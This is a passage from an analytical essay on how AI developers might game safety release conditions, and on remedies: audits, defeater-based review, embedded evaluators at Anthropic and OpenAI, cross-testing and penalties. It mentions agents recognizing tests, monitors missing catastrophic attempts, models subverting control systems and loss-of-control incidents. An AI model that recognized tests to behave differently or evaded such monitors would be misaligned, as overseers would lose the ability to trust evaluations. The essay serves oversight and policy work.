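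Even a pass achieved without gaming would leave a good deal of risk. Testers can plant only the kinds of misbehavior they have thought of, and a capable model's own misbehavior may look different. A 1% miss rate is also not obviously safe. If a model attempted something catastrophic ten times a year, the monitor would have nearly a 10% chance of missing at least one attempt. Whether that miss rate is acceptable depends on how often the model tries and whether anyone can stop it in time, so the condition still needs a safety case around it.

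Rival companies would also find the redraft much harder to agree on than a single number. They could therefore adopt perplexity first as a trigger for the fuller tests, set at a score well short of the dangerous range. A developer that gamed the trigger would delay those tests, but it would not be allowed to skip them if the capability mark also applied.

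## Who sets the criteria, who judges, and what follows a false pass

Even the redrafted condition leaves a good deal to judgment. Reviewers must decide whether an unsafe action was "serious" and whether a gap in the register has a good explanation. A developer that chooses those reviewers may get lenient decisions without anyone altering the numbers.

### Exact rules and broad standards

Legal scholars distinguish rules, which specify in advance what people may do, from standards, which leave a judge to decide case by case. The pass condition "at most 20 harmful runs in 30,000" is a rule, while "acceptably safe for customers" is a standard. A developer and its critics can predict how the rule will apply, but the developer can also stop improving the agent at exactly 20 harmful runs, or train it on near-copies of the test. A judge applying the standard could refuse such an agent, but could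 also be too generous, as credit analysts were when they gave debt higher ratings than their own model produced.

A good rule takes a lot of work to write but little to apply, while a standard requires a new investigation for each decision. Rules therefore suit decisions that recur in similar form, such as approving thousands of small training jobs. Frontier releases are few and each model differs from the last, which favors a standard if the parties can find a judge they trust.

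A regulator can combine fixed limits with a judge's discretion by letting the judge refuse a model that meets the limits but never approve one that fails them. Suppose the limits wrongly pass 5% of unsafe models and the judge catches half of those, so 2.5% get through. If the judge may also excuse failures, and does so for 10% of the unsafe models that failed, another 9.5% get through. The total is then 12%, which is worse than the 5% that the limits alone would pass. The drawback of one-way discretion is that a safe model may fail a badly drafted limit, and the judge cannot excuse it.

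### Robinson's case for culture

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and argued that the industry needs to look beyond rules and laws to its culture. In his resignation essay, which thezvi quotes, he says that he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw reports on 12 launches. As far as he knows, he never met a colleague who had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wants AI companies to draw on that expertise and to plan with enough redundancy that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster.

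thezvi goes further, arguing that determined people can game any rule and that without a strong safety culture there is no hope. The Nimrod's safety case is a good example of a requirement that failed this way, because the independent adviser signed it off without reading the reports. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI accepted the core of Robinson's criticism, that professional safety engineering has not taken enough root in AI.

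Outsiders can't easily check a company's culture. A company can hire a former nuclear engineer and ignore her. If regulators made release depend on a staff survey about safety, managers would soon learn how to raise the score, and employees with shares in the company would have a financial reason to help. An investigator could get evidence that is harder to fake by looking for launches that the company delayed after a junior employee objected, and asking what happened to that employee's career. This evidence could help a regulator decide how much discretion to allow a company, but it would be too slow to gather and too easy to dispute to serve as a pass condition for a particular model.

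### Auditors who choose their own measures

An auditor with enough access could examine both the numbers and the conduct behind them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information. The auditors would also review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, partly by interviewing staff about how the company makes decisions in practice.

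Brundage and colleagues name Goodhart's law as a specific risk to auditing, along with standards that take years to update while AI changes within months. Their general answer is to keep the goals of an audit fixed and let its methods change. They recognize the familiar dilemma: rigid standards encourage box-ticking, while flexible ones let companies shop for a favorable opinion. Their more exact proposals include the following:

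- Auditors define the metrics, decide how to bring out the behavior they are testing for, and set the criteria for success. They can widen the inquiry if something unexpected turns up.
- They register their questions and success criteria before they know the results.
- They test in an environment where the company can't observe or influence the tests. The company promises not to view, keep or train on the test material without consent.
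- They consider adding "canary" data, distinctive material that can later reveal whether a model trained on the test.
- They check that the model they tested is the one the company deploys.
- If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they draw an adverse inference.

The last proposal most directly addresses the choice of evidence. A company normally gains by withholding a bad result, but it gains much less if the auditor treats the missing result as bad.

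Brundage and colleagues also define four assurance levels, so that readers know how much an audit could have missed.

| Assurance level | Usual length | What it could still miss | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Any intentional concealment | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
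| 3, high | Several years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second for the leading companies. The choice affects how well audits guard against gaming, because they expect audits to detect cherry-picked results only from the second level upward. They loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for the first level and $1 million or more for the second. These are small sums for a frontier developer, so access and a shortage of qualified people are probably larger obstacles than money.

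An audit's conclusions would lapse when their assumptions fail. Auditors would state which model version, safety settings and form of deployment their conclusions cover, and a material change would trigger a downgrade or a new review. Nobody has yet agreed which changes are material. If a 10% rise in the harmful rate counted, a company could raise the rate by 63% without triggering a review, through ten updates that each raise it by 5%. Auditors could prevent this by comparing each update with the version they audited.

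The proposal would also bring work to some of its contributors, who include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. That is a reason to oversee the auditors, and Brundage and colleagues propose a body to do this, modeled on the one that oversees American financial auditors. It could revoke an auditor's credentials, and it might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to see whether the conclusions match.

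### Charging a reviewer with finding the holes

Auditors who mostly check a company's claims may miss what the company left out. In defeater-based review, a reviewer's job is to find specific reasons the safety case might be wrong, and the company has to answer each one in the case. Leveson thinks safety cases neglect this task.

Suppose a company claims that its agent takes harmful actions in under 0.1% of customers' tasks, and cites a clean test. The reviewer might object that the agent recognized the test, that real tasks last longer, or that the company tried twenty checkpoints. The company can answer with new evidence, such as results from limited real use, or narrow the claim, for example by blocking long tasks in the product. If it can do neither, it must record the objection as a remaining doubt, and whoever approves the release must explain why the doubt is tolerable. The reviewer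 can object to an answer too, for example because the customers in the limited trial may have given the agent unusually easy work.

The method depends on reviewers finding the important objections, or defeaters. Two reviewers working separately can roughly estimate how many they missed. If one finds 12 defeaters, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists, the second reviewer has found half of the first one's defeaters. If she also found about half of all defeaters, her 10 imply a total of about 20. The two lists contain 16 different defeaters, so about four are still missing. The number missing is probably higher, because an obscure flaw is likely to escape both reviewers.

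Reviewers also need a reason to search hard for defeaters. Paying for each one would produce many trivial ones, and an employee whose shares gain from a launch may prefer to find few. OpenAI's training guidelines already require a written dissent, but a member of its own staff writes it. An outside reviewer would have less to fear from the launch team, as long as the company could not quietly replace them next time.

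### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Its first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work.

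Accenture also has a joint business group with Anthropic that promotes Claude to other companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest. Anthropic will also pay Accenture for the evaluation, although *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

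The objection is sound even if everyone at Faculty is honest. A harsh report could cost Accenture sales elsewhere in the firm, and a reader can't tell whether that affected a close judgment. Unpaid evaluators have a milder version of the problem. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but according to NPR, it has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

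By mid-October, Anthropic had given METR more access than its other outside partners. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same systems access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question, but it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. The other partnerships were at an early stage, with weaker publication rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates biological risks, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

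METR has already disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also estimated, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold for AI research, two years of progress in one, is also a doubling, but from an earlier baseline. When estimates are this uncertain, an exact threshold does little to settle whether a model has crossed it, and the result depends on who judges the evidence.

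Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. METR was able to disclose this, so readers can judge how far to trust the published version, but they can't check the reasoning.

### Narrower access at OpenAI

Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI in September, but the arrangements the company announced on November 16 are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

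The terms differ for Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the systems meant to control them. METR will begin by studying misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyze models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than to an audit.

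Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, unpaid review of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give a complete report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

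NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. According to thezvi, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim, but not what the claim was. Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI so much control over the terms.

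OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The pilots may still find important failures. thezvi's more serious complaint is that none of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A company could game a release condition through its choice of checkpoint even if all four did excellent work on other questions.

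In September OpenAI asked for time to fix the faults that assessors find before the assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a security hole that attackers could exploit. But if a report describes only the repaired model, readers won't learn that the company's own tests missed the fault. Assessors should therefore also publish the results from before the repair.

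Evaluators also have little time before a release. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days and got four, according to NPR. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

### Rivals as testers, and who writes the standards

A competitor has no need to please the company it tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, reported on September 22 that the two companies were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. Neither would keep the other's data. The terms could still change at that point.

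Under cross-testing, people with the skill and the motive to find faults would examine a company's models. But the reported deal covers models already on sale, so it could catch a false pass sooner but not prevent one, and it would not cover models used only inside the companies. Two companies that expect to test each other every few months might also start to go easy on each other, though publishing all results would make that harder.

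Common standards would limit each developer's freedom to write its own criteria. In September OpenAI called on the US to lead an international effort to develop them. They would cover progress toward AI that improves itself, human oversight of automated research, incident reporting and the adequacy of safeguards. OpenAI did not want the standards to become licensing requirements automatically. According to OpenAI, the industry still had no standard even for embedded evaluation as of November 18. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for evaluators, but they adopt it voluntarily.

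If developers write the common standards, they will know best what is technically possible and which measures their models already satisfy. Barr's objection to one-sided comments on the Federal Reserve's models applies here. A standards body could partly address it by paying independent researchers to look for errors that make a test too lenient, and by giving people from outside the industry enough votes to block a change.

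### What a false pass costs

Audits, defeater-based review, embedded evaluators and cross-testing work mainly by detecting gaming. Some also make gaming less likely to succeed, for example when auditors choose tests that the company can't prepare for. But if the company faces no consequences when it is caught, better detection gives it little reason to stop.

Suppose a company can gain $300 million by gaming a condition and launching three months early. If outsiders discover the false pass, the company must withdraw the model and loses $600 million in future sales. The table gives the expected loss, with and without a $1 billion penalty.

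| Chance of discovery | Withdrawal only | Withdrawal and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $30 million | $80 million |
| 20% | $120 million | $320 million |
| 60% | $360 million | $960 million |

Gaming the pass conditions is profitable unless the expected loss exceeds $300 million. Withdrawal alone makes the expected loss that large if discovery is likely, and the penalty does so at a 20% chance of discovery. Neither is enough if the chance of discovery is 5%.

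Withdrawal after an incident discourages gaming, but only weakly where the risk is a rare disaster, because most false passes will never cause an incident. The company also keeps what it has already earned. Regulators can penalize the gaming itself, such as leaving a test run out of the register, before anyone gets hurt. Regulators should set lower penalties for companies that report their own mistakes, or few will report any.

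Liability, the duty to pay for harm, also affects the incentive, but only up to the amount the company can pay. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most that much, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. Insurance requirements could help with moderate losses, but no insurer could cover the largest ones.

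Lawsuits can also aid detection, because courts can demand records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and blamed a culture of putting growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and the report does not mention a gamed release condition. Still, a court might learn more about the company's culture than an assessor who can speak freely only to approved employees. But companies afraid of lawsuits may write down fewer doubts, which would weaken hazard logs and written dissents. A law could counter this by penalizing missing records more heavily than candid ones.

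Auditors face liability as well. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors have far less money than developers and may refuse to examine the riskiest systems. They propose legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow established practice, but not for careless ones.

Fixed rules for revising criteria address the incentive to change the wording. The redrafted condition, for example, bars changes for models whose training has begun, though stricter limits could still apply immediately. An outside body could decide whether a rival's conduct justifies an exception, since the developer that wants the exception is a poor judge of it.

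Such rules would delay a determined company more than stop it, because the company can loosen the limit now for the next model it trains. They also don't prevent a company from interpreting "harmful action" more narrowly without changing the text. An auditor could keep a public record of how the company has interpreted each term, and apply the earlier interpretation to any model already in training.
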